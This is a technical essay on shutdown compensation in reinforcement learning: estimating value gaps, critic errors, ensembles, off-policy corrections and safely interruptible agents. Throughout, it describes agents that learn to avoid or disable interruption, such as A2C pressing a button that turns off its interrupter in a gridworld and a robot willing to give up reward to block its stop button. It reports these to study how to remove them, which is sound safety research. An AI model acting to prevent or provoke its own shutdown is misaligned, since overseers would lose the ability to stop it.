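A disagreement between short and long returns can show that the state is missing information. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) compares the values that an agent learns with two settings of λ, such as 0 and 1. It proves that the values are equal if the state has the Markov property, and that if they differ under at least one policy, they differ under almost every policy. With a late crate that costs 5, the one-step gap is 1 and the full-return gap is 6, so the designer learns that the state is incomplete.

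The test requires a lot of data when the omission is small. The difference between the two estimated gaps includes the noise from the 18 later steps on both branches, so its variance is (2 × 18/0.1)/n = 360/n. If the late crate means a loss of 0.5, the standard deviation of this difference is 0.67 at 800 trajectories, where the flag becomes worthwhile. Reducing it to 0.25, half the size of the effect, takes 5,760 trajectories. The designer should also compare the gaps themselves, because Allen and colleagues summarise the disagreement over all situations, weighted by how often they occur, and a rarely pressed button would hardly affect that figure.

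They also found an exception in a small task called Parity Check, where the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up or down depending on whether they match. Each observation on its own has an expected return of 0, so the two estimates agree even though the agent needs a memory to choose correctly. This exception is harmless for compensation while the policy stays the same, because there is no bias to correct when the one-step gap equals the full-return gap.

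Allen and colleagues then trained agents to reduce the disagreement as they learned what to remember, and these agents beat otherwise similar ones in four large games and search tasks. This only partly answers Cheikhi and Russo's open question, because a state that records the entire past also passes the test. The method therefore discourages agents from remembering too little, but not from remembering too much.

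### When no state ever recurs

A language-model agent's state usually records the entire past, because it is the text so far. Siboni (2026) points out in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* that only one history can lead to a given text, so the possible states form a tree whose branches never rejoin. This holds even when the agent's tools return random results, because the text includes those results. If a pause leaves a message in the text, the paused and continuing branches never reach the same state. The designer could make them meet at once by deleting the message when the agent resumes, but the estimate would be biased if something outside the text, such as a file or a deadline, had changed during the pause.

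For a robot with cameras and continuous movements, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so any pooling depends on the neural network making similar predictions for similar states. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents need bootstrapping to combine pieces of experience in this way. In one test, agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a bootstrapping method succeeded almost every time, while two full-return methods did much worse than on the moves they had practised. With four boxes, the bootstrapping method also failed completely.

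In another test, agents practised moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Two of the three full-return methods did nearly as well with three boxes as with two, and enlarging the critic made more difference than switching to bootstrapping. Pooling may therefore give bootstrapping less of an advantage in large networks than in a table. But success at moving boxes, like the game scores, is only indirect evidence of how accurately a critic estimates the gap between two values.

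A designer can also merge similar states deliberately. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that learn by imitating recorded actions that led to a given goal. These agents rarely combined pieces of different trajectories, even with ten times as much data. Grouping nearby states and joining trajectories that passed through the same group improved results on five of six maze tasks, and grouping by position alone improved them further.

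The method requires a measure of distance between states and assumes that nearby states lead to similar futures. For a robot that has paused, a distance based only on position would ignore the flag and group states from the two branches together. If the pause delays a crate, this grouping would reintroduce the bias the flag was meant to prevent. A neural critic can have the same problem without any deliberate grouping if the flag is one input among thousands and has little effect on its predictions.

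## Whether the critic errs alike on both branches

Some of a critic's errors remain no matter how much data of the same kind the robot collects. The critic may be unable to represent the true values, or bootstrapping may keep feeding its mistakes back into its targets. *DisCor* warns that such errors may persist even if the agent keeps gathering new experience. How these errors affect the compensation depends on whether they are the same on both branches.

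### A common error and a fixed shutdown value

Suppose the critic overestimates the value of every state by 10. For a final shutdown, it predicts 110 for the working robot and 10 for the robot that has powered off, so the learned gap is 100, which is correct. If the designer replaces the second prediction with the known value of 0, the gap becomes 110, because the error in the first prediction is no longer canceled by an equal error in the second.

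TD soon makes the two errors unequal, so their initial equality is a weak reason to learn V_S when its value is known. Suppose TD updates every state once from the present predictions. The target for a working state is 9.9 too high, because it contains γ times the error at the next state. The powered-off state has no next state, so its target is 0 and its error disappears. The learned gap is now 109.9. After 50 such updates, the error in V_C is still 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6. In a pause, every state has a next state, so the errors on both branches shrink together and the gap stays at 1.99.

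The software could instead treat the powered-off state as one that leads back to itself. The critic's error in that state would then shrink as slowly as its errors in other states, and these errors would keep cancelling. But any other error in the powered-off state would persist too. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) includes this in its error bound as γ times the probability of an ending times the size of the value the critic wrongly adds after it.

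Let e_C and e_S be the critic's errors in predicting the continuation and shutdown values. The estimated gap between the values is wrong by e_C − e_S if the critic learns both, and by e_C if V_S is fixed at its known value. Learning V_S therefore reduces the error only when e_S has the same sign as e_C and is less than twice as large as e_C in magnitude. Without evidence that the errors follow this pattern, the designer should use the known value.

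The errors can also have opposite signs. Weaver and Baxter give an example with two states, A and B, and a critic with a single adjustable weight, whose prediction for A is always twice its prediction for B. The true values under the best policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B, but the critic learns 1.76 and 0.88, which give the smallest squared error possible under that constraint. The true difference, A minus B, is −0.80, but the learned difference is +0.88. If A and B were the continuing and shutdown values, the robot would receive a bonus when it should receive a penalty, and more data would not correct this.

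### Leakage across the shutdown boundary

A neural network can make the same kind of mistake around a press of the stop button. The robot's cameras show the same aisle just before and just after the press, so only the flag that records it distinguishes the two situations. But if the press starts a shutdown routine, the value falls from 100 to 9.6.

Suppose 99% of the training data for this aisle comes from a working robot and 1% from a robot in its shutdown routine. A network that ignored the flag would minimise its squared error by predicting the weighted average, 99.1, for both. A network that mostly uses the flag might predict 90% of the true value plus 10% of this average, which gives 99.9 for continuing and 18.6 for shutting down. Nearly all the error is in the shutdown value, and the estimated gap is 81.4 instead of 90.4. More data in the same proportions would not change the average.

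Bootstrapping can carry such an error to states that look nothing like the ones where it arose. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) named this leakage propagation in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*. Their agent moved at random across a two-dimensional map, and the critic's only input was the agent's coordinates. In one map, a wall completely separated two rooms and only the lower room contained a reward, so the true value of every point in the upper room was 0. They trained one network on full returns and another with TD, using the same 100 trajectories, and compared the predictions with average returns from 1,000 simulated runs at each point on a grid.

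Both networks overestimated the value of points just above the wall, because those points have almost the same coordinates as valuable points just below it. With full returns, the error stayed in a narrow band. With TD, it spread through much of the upper room, because TD updated each point's estimate using its neighbours' inflated estimates. TD also seemed to underestimate the value of the room with the reward. Errors in opposite directions add up when one value is subtracted from the other.

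Penedones and colleagues also solve a simple case exactly. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the agent moves up with probability p, which is below 1/2, and otherwise down. All rewards are 0, so every true value is 0, but the critic is forced to predict α at state 0. TD then settles on

V̂(s) = αrˢ, with r = (1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)γ²))/(2pγ)

When p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, r is 0.73 and 5% of the error remains ten states away. When γ = 0.99, r is 0.96 and 64% remains. Full returns would give the correct value of 0 at every state except the first.

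The reason for this spread also shows when TD makes errors alike. Penedones and colleagues use a result by Yann Ollivier for reversible processes, in which the agent makes each transition as often as its reverse. In these, TD minimises

γ · ½ Σ μ(s)P(s′|s)(e(s′) − e(s))² + (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)e(s)²

where e(s) is the critic's error, μ(s) is the share of time spent in s, and the first sum runs over all pairs of states. With γ = 0.99, 99% of the weight is on differences between the errors of successive states. TD will accept a large error if neighbouring states share it. This helps with a one-step pause that returns the robot to where it stopped, because the robot moves back and forth between the two states being compared. It does not help with a final shutdown, since the robot never comes back.

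### Later tests and possible remedies

*Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on six maps and four Atari games. On most of the maps, full returns were more accurate with plenty of data, and TD was more accurate when data was scarce. On the Atari games, TD did well with every amount of data tested. Leakage is therefore not inevitable in a large network, although full returns might have overtaken TD with far more data.

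One compromise between TD and full returns trains three networks on full returns and uses them to compute a 95% confidence interval for each state's value. The algorithm uses the TD target if it lies inside the interval and the interval's midpoint otherwise. Averaged over all ten tasks, this beat both TD and full returns. A designer could apply the same check to the shutdown and continuation branches separately, but the interval will be unreliable for the shutdown branch if the data contains only a few presses of the shutdown button.

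Networks trained with TD may also generalise less than the simple account of leakage assumes. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) measured how an update at one moment of an Atari game changes the critic's loss at moments up to 30 steps away. The effect was more than ten times smaller with bootstrapped targets than with fixed ones. A critic trained with bootstrapped targets should therefore leak less across the shutdown boundary. But what it learns from the many working states will also carry over less to the few paused ones, so the errors on the two branches are less likely to stay equal.

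A better description of the state can prevent leakage. In their maps, Penedones and colleagues transformed the coordinates by hand so that points on opposite sides of a wall lay far apart, and TD's errors fell sharply. They also trained a transformation to predict how far apart in time two states are, which gave a smaller improvement. The robot's designer could give the network separate outputs for the pressed and unpressed states. This would stop the two values from leaking into each other through the final layer, but errors that arise in the separate outputs would no longer cancel.

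### Errors that grow with the number of backups

Even where the values change smoothly, each backup, meaning an update towards a bootstrapped target, can add a small error. If every backup adds ε and passes on γ times the error at the next state, the total after D backups is

e = ε(1 + γ + … + γᴰ⁻¹) = ε(1 − γᴰ)/(1 − γ)

When γ is close to 1, this is approximately Dε, the limit that *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) gives for a chain of D backups.

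Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether such errors build up in practice. Their task is a combination lock, a chain of 256 to 4,096 states where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so the true values are known. They trained Q-learning networks with one-step and 64-step targets on data that covered all the states evenly. The two methods had similar TD errors, but the one-step method's value estimates had much larger errors, which grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

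A low TD error is therefore poor evidence that a value is accurate, because it only shows that successive predictions agree. Training may not produce a low TD error, either. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, *One for All* (2026) found TD errors of about 10 on values of about 100 after training. The true values in that task jump sharply from one state to the next, as they do at a shutdown.

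The order of training matters as well as the number of backups. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) used the same lock to train critics to predict the number of steps between two states. With 2,048 states and 64-step targets, information from the end has to pass through up to 31 backups. Their method repeatedly splits each path in half, which reduces this to 5, and trains on the short pieces first. For pairs at least half the lock apart, 64-step TD had an average error of 9.10 steps, while the new method's error stayed nearly flat as the lock grew and was 1.78 with 1,024 states. When they kept the halving but trained on the pieces in random order, the error with 2,048 states was 9.14, no better than TD.

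These are errors in single values, and their effect on the gap depends on whether both branches share them. The formula shows when they do. Suppose that each backup adds 0.1 in the same direction, with γ = 0.99 and work that has no fixed end:

| Kind of shutdown | Error in V_C | Error in V_S | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final shutdown | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Routine of five steps | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
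| Pause of two steps | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The robot goes back to work after the short pause, so the value of the shutdown branch depends on the same long chain of backups as V_C. During a routine, by contrast, only five backups separate the press from the end, so V_S is nearly right and almost all the error in V_C enters the gap. If the critic has trained little on the paused states and adds 0.5 at each of them instead of 0.1, the gap for the pause is wrong by 0.4 × 1.99, or about 0.8.

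Errors in random directions do less harm than errors that share a sign. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that if each update adds random noise with variance σ², the long-run squared error is at most σ²/(1 − γ²). With a standard deviation of 0.1 per update, this bound gives a typical error of about 0.7, compared with 10 when every error has the same sign. Errors tend to share a sign when the algorithm bootstraps from the action with the highest predicted value, as Q-learning does, because this favours predictions that are too high.

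Longer returns reduce the build-up because a sum of observed rewards contains no errors from intermediate predictions (*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, 2026). With ten-step returns and the same error of 0.1 per backup, the total error in V_C falls from 10 to 0.1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 1. On five difficult simulated tasks, mostly with robots, Jeon and Lee report an average success rate of 11% for one-step TD and 49% for the n-step version.

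A single large error at the end of a branch, by contrast, matters less the longer the branch is, because each step discounts it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) finds that the error in the last prediction often dominates in short simulated rollouts but shrinks exponentially in longer ones. If the critic overrates the parking bay by 9 and the robot reaches it four steps after the press, V_S is 8.6 too high. The same error 100 steps along the continuing branch would raise V_C by only 3.3. A short shutdown routine is therefore most vulnerable to leakage near its end, while long work is most vulnerable to the build-up of small errors. Leakage narrows the gap between V_C and V_S by raising V_S, and a build-up of overestimates widens it by raising V_C. These errors might cancel out in a particular robot, but the designer has no reason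 to expect that.

### Error bars for the gap

As with sampling noise, the uncertainty of the gap depends on the covariance of the two estimates as well as on their variances. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is a set of critics with different random starting weights, and see how far their predictions disagree. Suppose four critics give these values for a two-step pause:

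| Critic | V_C | V_S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 93.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 99 | 96.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 101 | 99 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 105 | 103 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Treating the two values as independent gives the gap a standard deviation of √(4.2² + 4.0²) = 5.8, about 14 times too large. The designer might then reject a usable estimate or run unnecessary rollouts. If leakage dominates, assuming independence makes the standard deviation too small. Critics that rely less on the flag predict a lower V_C and a higher V_S, so the covariance is negative. With standard deviations of 5 and a correlation of −0.5, the gap has a standard deviation of 8.7, but assuming independence would give 7.1. Subtracting within each critic first, as in the last column, accounts for the covariance in both cases.

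The spread is informative only if each critic learns from its own predictions. Many algorithms compute one target from the whole ensemble and train every critic on it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that for very wide networks, a shared target keeps the spread the same after every round of updates, however many uncertain steps lie ahead. With separate targets, the uncertainty accumulates along the path.

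When critics share a target, the spread between them can greatly understate the error of their average. Suppose that each of four critics makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 every time it fits a target, and that γ is 0.99. If each critic has its own target, the variance of its accumulated error is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … ≈ 50, so the standard deviation is 7.1. The average of the four then has a standard deviation of 7.1/√4 ≈ 3.5, which the spread between them correctly implies. If all four instead learn from a target based on their average prediction, the error of the average still accumulates to 3.5, because it enters every later target. But the critics now differ only by their latest fitting errors, so their spread is 1 and the implied error of the average is 0.5, seven times too small.

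For a final shutdown, the gap has this same error. If the shutdown is only a one-step pause and both branches then reach the same state, the shared prediction cancels within each critic, and both methods correctly give the average gap a standard deviation of 0.7. Shared targets are therefore most misleading when the branches do not return to the same state.

Ghasemipour and colleagues studied deliberately pessimistic targets, set to the ensemble's average minus its standard deviation. In 221 of 1,000 simulations with shared targets, the penalty for uncertainty raised at least one estimate instead of lowering it. In tests where a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate mazes, agents with shared targets failed completely, while agents with separate targets beat the best earlier results. Ensembles that save computation by having the critics share most of one network were unreliable in the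 same mazes.

Even a well-built ensemble measures only how much its members disagree. If all four critics make the same limited use of the shutdown flag, they will all estimate a gap of about 81 when the true gap is 90. Comparing their estimates with full returns from both branches would reveal the error.

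## Learning the continuing value from experience that contains shutdowns

Full returns can reveal a critic's errors only if they measure the quantity the designer wants. Recorded returns often do not, because later shutdowns cut them short. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.95, and after each step there is a 10% chance that someone shuts it down for good. Without shutdowns, its continuing value would be 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. In the recorded data, the robot collects each further reward only if it is still running, so the average full return is

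1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 1/0.145 ≈ 6.9

Continuing with probability α has the same effect as reducing the discount factor from γ to γα. This effect is a source of error in compensation, but *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses it deliberately to make agents avoid steps that break a safety limit.

A payment of 6.9 would be right for a single press if the robot received nothing at any later shutdown. But if it receives a payment C at every shutdown, the value of leaving the button alone satisfies

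V = 1 + 0.95 × (0.9V + 0.1C)

With C = 6.9, V is 11.4. A robot that permanently blocked the button would get 20, so it would give up rewards worth up to 8.6 to block it. This incentive disappears only when C = 20, which makes V equal to 20. Compensation based on the recorded returns is therefore about 13 too low.

### Interruptions that override the robot's actions

Some learning algorithms already ignore certain interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task when it learns, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though the designer cares more about the boxes outside.

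Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, in which the robot keeps acting but someone else determines its actions. This resembles a pause or a shutdown routine more than a final shutdown. They compare Q-learning with Sarsa, a method that learns the value of the actions the robot actually takes. The targets are

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the highest prediction over all actions a′

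Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot takes next

An interruption changes how often the robot takes each action, but it does not change the reward or the next state that follows a given action. Q-learning's target depends only on these and on the best prediction at the next state, so its average is the same with or without interruptions. Sarsa's target includes the forced action. If an interruption occurs in s′ with probability q and the robot otherwise takes the best action, the average target is

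r + γ(q · Q(s′, forced action) + (1 − q) · max Q(s′, a′))

Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in a task with a discount factor of 0.5. The robot can earn 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, for a value of 1.8. It can also earn 1 per step by regularly visiting a second place, which would be worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions there force an action with no reward at least half the time, the second option is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns to avoid the second place, whereas Q-learning still learns that the second option is better.

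A small change fixes Sarsa. During an interruption, the algorithm computes the target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version, Safe Sarsa, converges to the same values as Q-learning.

Their proofs assume a finite number of states, bounded rewards, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a task in which the robot can get from any state to any other. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible if it obeys every interruption, so they let it ignore some. In one schedule, on the n-th visit to a state, the robot takes a random action with probability 1/√n and ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n. The chance of a random action during an ignored interruption is then 1/n, and because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the robot still tries every action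 infinitely often. After 10,000 visits to a state, it still ignores 1% of interruptions there, which is a serious drawback in a safety device unless the robot does this part of its learning in a simulator.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on whether the target uses the policy's own next action or the action the robot actually carries out. Researchers often explain the difference by saying that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, and that Sarsa is on-policy, but this distinction does not predict the outcome. The paper also extends the result for Q-learning to any modification of the robot's actions, including modifications that depend on its policy. Methods that only compare the total rewards of whole policies, such as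 evolution strategies, do learn to avoid interruptions. However, an algorithm that ignores all modifications will not learn to prevent damage to the robot's own motors, because that damage also changes the actions the robot can carry out.

An early experiment fits this account. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small warehouse in which the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal that gives a reward of 50. An interruption in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends, and the agent loses 1 per step for up to 100 steps. A button away from the direct path disables the interruption. Ignoring walking time, being interrupted turns a return of 50 into one of about −100, so a 50% chance of it lowers the expected return by about 75. A detour to the button lowers the return by far less, because the grid is at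 most ten by ten cells.

In DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems*, A2C, which learns the value of the policy it follows, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, went straight to the goal. The theorem does not quite cover this task, since the interruption holds the agent in its cell instead of choosing its action, so Rainbow's behaviour is encouraging but doesn't confirm the proof.

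### Keeping the critic's prediction at a shutdown

Even Q-learning underestimates the continuing value if the software records a final shutdown as the end of the episode. The target after a shutdown is then r alone, so the average target is 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × Q, and Q again settles at 6.9.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, solve the same problem for a different kind of ending. Training software often resets a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps to give it more varied experience. If the robot is meant to work indefinitely, this cut-off is not part of its task, and the rewards that would have followed should still count. Their method, partial-episode bootstrapping, uses the target

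r if the task itself ends

r + γV̂(s′) otherwise, including at a cut-off

where s′ is the state in which the cut-off occurs. They point out that the method is valid for any early ending that the task itself did not cause.

Paying the gap at a final shutdown produces exactly this target. The shutdown value is 0, so the payment is C = V̂(s′) − 0. The robot receives it on arriving in s′, and the target is

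r + γ(0 + C) = r + γV̂(s′)

The same holds for a pause or a shutdown routine if the target and the payment use the same estimate V̂_S of the shutdown value:

r + γ(V̂_S(s′) + [V̂_C(s′) − V̂_S(s′)]) = r + γV̂_C(s′)

The estimate of the shutdown value cancels, so an error in it cannot affect what the critic learns about continuing. (The payment itself still includes the error.)

A critic that stores its predictions in a table can learn the continuing value even though it is trained on a payment set by its own predictions. The target is the same whether or not a shutdown occurred, so the update is the ordinary one-step backup for a process without shutdowns. Each update includes a real reward and discounts the critic's own prediction, which corrects errors in that prediction. As in the bound by Kearns and Singh, each round of average updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the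 example, predictions that start at 0 rise towards 20 (1, 1.95, 2.85, ...), and predictions that start at 200 fall towards 20 (191, 182.45, ...).

This argument requires the robot to continue at least sometimes from every state in which a shutdown can occur. Suppose someone always shuts it down at a certain door, and the critic's initial prediction of the continuing value there is 50. The robot never continues from the door, so it gets no experience that could correct the prediction, and the reward for being shut down there stays at 50. The step before the door appears to be worth 1 + 0.95 × 50 = 48.5, compared with 20 elsewhere, so the robot learns to head for the door. The requirement resembles Orseau and Armstrong's condition on exploration. A designer who cannot let the robot ignore presses could collect the missing experience in a simulator.

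As in the earlier coin example, the state must also contain whatever made the supervisor press the button. Otherwise the critic would value a robot with a failing wheel as if its wheels were sound.

Replaying old transitions can cause a further error if the software stores the payment as part of the reward and never updates it. With a stored payment of 6.9, the critic settles at 11.4 instead of 20. The software should store the state s′ and recompute the payment from the current critic. Pardo and colleagues found a related effect in a simple maze. A larger memory of past transitions badly slowed Q-learning with ordinary handling of time limits, but made almost no difference with partial-episode bootstrapping.

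In their best-known result, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, after training with PPO and partial-episode bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. After training with bootstrapping in 50-step episodes, the agent reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than one trained with standard PPO. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found clear gains from bootstrapping with a different algorithm, especially for simulated robots that often reached the time limit.

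These experiments are good evidence that a critic can learn from its own predictions at a cut-off without becoming unstable. But their cut-offs were time limits, which arrive whatever the robot is doing. People tend to press a stop button in particular situations, so the critic may have little experience of continuing from those states.

### Longer returns

Counting more observed rewards makes the problem worse, because a longer return is more likely to run into a shutdown. Suppose the critic already makes the correct prediction of 20 everywhere, but the software treats a shutdown as an ending with no payment. The TD error is 0 after an ordinary step and 1 − 20 = −19 after a step that ends in a shutdown. The robot is still running after k steps with probability 0.9ᵏ, so the average error of a lambda-return is

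−1.9 × (1 + 0.855λ + (0.855λ)² + …) = −1.9/(1 − 0.855λ)

For λ = 1 this is −13.1, the whole shortfall.

One repair is to cut the trace at the shutdown. The return then includes the rewards up to that point and adds the critic's prediction for the state where the shutdown occurred. Pardo and colleagues made this change to generalized advantage estimation, and it was the only change to the estimator they needed. With a correct critic the bias disappears. If the critic is wrong by the same amount e everywhere, every TD error is wrong by −0.05e, and the share of e that remains in the return is

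1 − 0.05/(1 − 0.855λ)

| λ | Bias with a correct critic, shutdown counted as 0 | Share of the critic's error that remains, trace cut at shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.9 | 95% |
| 0.5 | −3.3 | 91% |
| 0.9 | −8.2 | 78% |
| 1 | −13.1 | 66% |

Even with λ = 1, two thirds of the critic's error remains, however many returns the designer averages. The break-even numbers for full returns therefore apply only to rollouts without shutdowns, not to recorded data in which shutdowns are common. Long returns still help to train the critic. Ten rounds of learning from these targets reduce its error to 60% of the original with λ = 0, and to 1.5% with λ = 1.

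Importance weighting removes the critic's error altogether. It gives more weight to the experience that shutdowns make rare. In the example, the robot collects the reward k steps ahead with probability 0.9ᵏ, so the algorithm divides that reward by 0.9ᵏ. The average is then exactly 20, but the noise is enormous. With the discount included, the reward 20 steps ahead has a weight of (0.95/0.9)²⁰, or about 2.9, while the reward for the present step has a weight of 1. The expected square of the k-th term is

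0.9ᵏ × (0.95/0.9)²ᵏ = (0.95²/0.9)ᵏ ≈ 1.003ᵏ

This grows with k, so the variance is infinite. It is finite only if the chance of continuing exceeds γ², which is 0.9025 here. With a 5% chance of shutdown, the weights and the discount cancel, and each weighted return is the number of steps the robot completed. The average is 20 and the standard deviation is 19.5, so it takes 380 returns to estimate the value with a standard deviation of 1.

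Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, studies what happens when interruptions become more frequent during learning. Estimates from weighted full returns converge to the right values if, in the n-th episode, the robot follows its own policy at each state with probability at least 1/log n. If that probability falls as fast as 1/(n log n), the estimates can fail to converge even though every possible history recurs infinitely often. In Armstrong's counterexample, the true value is −2, the average of two equally likely outcomes of −1 and −3. Interruptions make the outcome of −1 ever rarer, but each time it occurs, its weight is so large that it outweighs everything before it. The estimate from one standard version of the method then jumps back to nearly −1, while the estimate from the other falls ever further below the true value.

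The simplest fix is to discard every episode that contains a shutdown. If shutdowns are unrelated to what the robot does or what would have happened next, this only wastes data, though it can waste most of it. In the robot example, only 0.5% of runs reach 50 steps without a shutdown. But if shutdowns depend on the robot's situation, discarding those episodes skews the sample. In an example from *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, action b is worth γ/2, while action a is worth only γ/3 because it sometimes leads to a bad state. A supervisor interrupts the agent whenever it enters that state, and the algorithm deletes the episode. Only the good outcomes of a remain in the data, so its estimated value doubles to 2γ/3. The agent then prefers a, which also makes it more likely to be interrupted. Weighting could in principle correct this, but it would add the noise and require the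 conditions already described.

### One critic for two mixed policies

If shutdowns change the robot's prospects only slightly, a critic trained on the mixed data can estimate the gap well without correction. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li et al., 2022) shows this for a related problem. An online company gives a new feature to randomly chosen customers and wants to know how much the average reward per step would differ between giving it to everyone and giving it to nobody. Comparing the two groups of customers is misleading, because those who received the feature may buy stock that the others would have bought.

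Their differences-in-Q's estimator trains one critic on the mixed data and takes both values from it:

Σₛ ρ(s) [Q(s, 1) − Q(s, 0)]

ρ(s) is the share of time the system spends in state s during the experiment, and the actions 1 and 0 are applying and not applying the feature. Q is the value of taking an action once and then returning to the random mixture.

A small version of their rental example shows why this works. There is a single flat, and at each step a customer is as likely to arrive as any current rental is to end. A customer who finds the flat free rents it with probability 0.5, or 0.6 with the feature. Applying the feature to everyone would raise the number of rentals per step from 0.1667 to 0.1875, an increase of 0.0208. Comparing customers with and without the feature gives 0.0323, which is 55% too high because it ignores later customers who find the flat occupied. In the mixed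 data, each extra rental prevents 0.35 later rentals on average. The critic subtracts this loss, giving an estimate of 0.0323 × 0.65, or about 0.0208, within 0.1% of the true increase.

Farias and colleagues prove a general bound. Let δ be the most that the feature changes the probabilities of the next state, and let κ, between 0 and 1, measure how slowly the system forgets its starting state. Then

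bias ≤ constant × (largest reward) × δ²/(1 − κ)²

The simple comparison has a bias of order δ, the same order as the effect itself. The critic captures the main consequence of the feature, which is that the system spends its time in different states. It does not capture the combined effect of several changed actions, which is of order δ².

Differences-in-Q's also has modest variance. The bound on its standard deviation grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ_min, where ρ_min is the share of time spent in the least visited state. An unbiased estimator must estimate what happens in states that one of the pure policies would visit often but the mixture rarely visits. Farias and colleagues prove that, for one family of examples, the standard deviation of any unbiased estimator is larger than that of differences-in-Q's by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. In a simulated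 rental market with 5,000 states, differences-in-Q's had a smaller typical error than every alternative they tried, at every experiment length. A specialised experimental design can do better when demand far exceeds supply.

For compensation, the designer needs the difference Q(s, 1) − Q(s, 0) at the state where someone presses the button, not an average over states. The theorem does not cover this directly, but the same distinction between small and large changes applies. Suppose that the 10% chance after each step is now a chance of a two-step pause. A critic trained on the mixed data, with no payments, learns the value

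W = 1 + 0.95 × (0.9W + 0.1 × 0.95²W), so W ≈ 16.9

This is 3.1 below the uninterrupted value of 20. The estimated gap for one pause, (1 − 0.95²)W, is off by only 0.3, at 1.65 instead of 1.95. For a final shutdown, the same approach gives a gap of 6.9 instead of 20. A final shutdown changes the next state completely, so δ is 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The designer can also remove the remaining error for the pause. If the robot receives the estimated gap as a reward at every pause and the critic counts that reward, the target is again r + γV̂_C(s′). The continuing value rises to 20 and the gap to 1.95, although the data contain as many pauses as before.

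## Whether the gap must be right in fact or only by the agent's own estimates

The compensating reward is meant to leave the agent with no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown. If the agent chooses its actions by comparing the critic's predictions, this reward has to match the predicted gap, even if that is far from the true gap. If the agent instead learns from the rewards it collects, the compensating reward has to match the true gap.

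### Indifference by the agent's own estimates

Suppose the robot picks whichever course its critic rates higher. Shutdown plus compensation is then worth

V̂_S + (V̂_C − V̂_S) = V̂_C

The payment equals the gap between the critic's two predictions, so the robot rates pausing with the payment exactly as high as continuing, however wrong those predictions are. In the two-step pause, the true values are 100 for continuing and 98.01 for pausing, so the correct payment is 1.99. If the critic predicts 105 and 93 instead, the payment is 12, and the robot rates both courses at 105.

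An accurate compensatory reward would work worse for this robot. With a compensatory reward of 1.99, the robot would rate pausing at 94.99 and continuing at 105, so it would sacrifice reward of up to 0.4 × 10.01, or about 4, to lower the chance of a press by 0.4. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate the compensatory reward from the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is mistaken.

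They derive the repair for Sarsa in the same way. If an interruption replaces the agent's next action, a, with another action, a′, they correct the update by

αγ[Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate. Both values come from the agent's own table, so the repair is exact even if every entry in the table is wrong.

### Learning from the rewards actually received

Many agents have a separate actor, a policy that training shifts towards actions with high returns. If training measures those returns from the rewards that follow, the critic's opinion of the shutdown no longer matters. Let ε be the amount by which the payment exceeds the true gap. With a probability p of shutdown, the expected reward is

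(1 − p)V_C + p(V_S + V_C − V_S + ε) = V_C + pε

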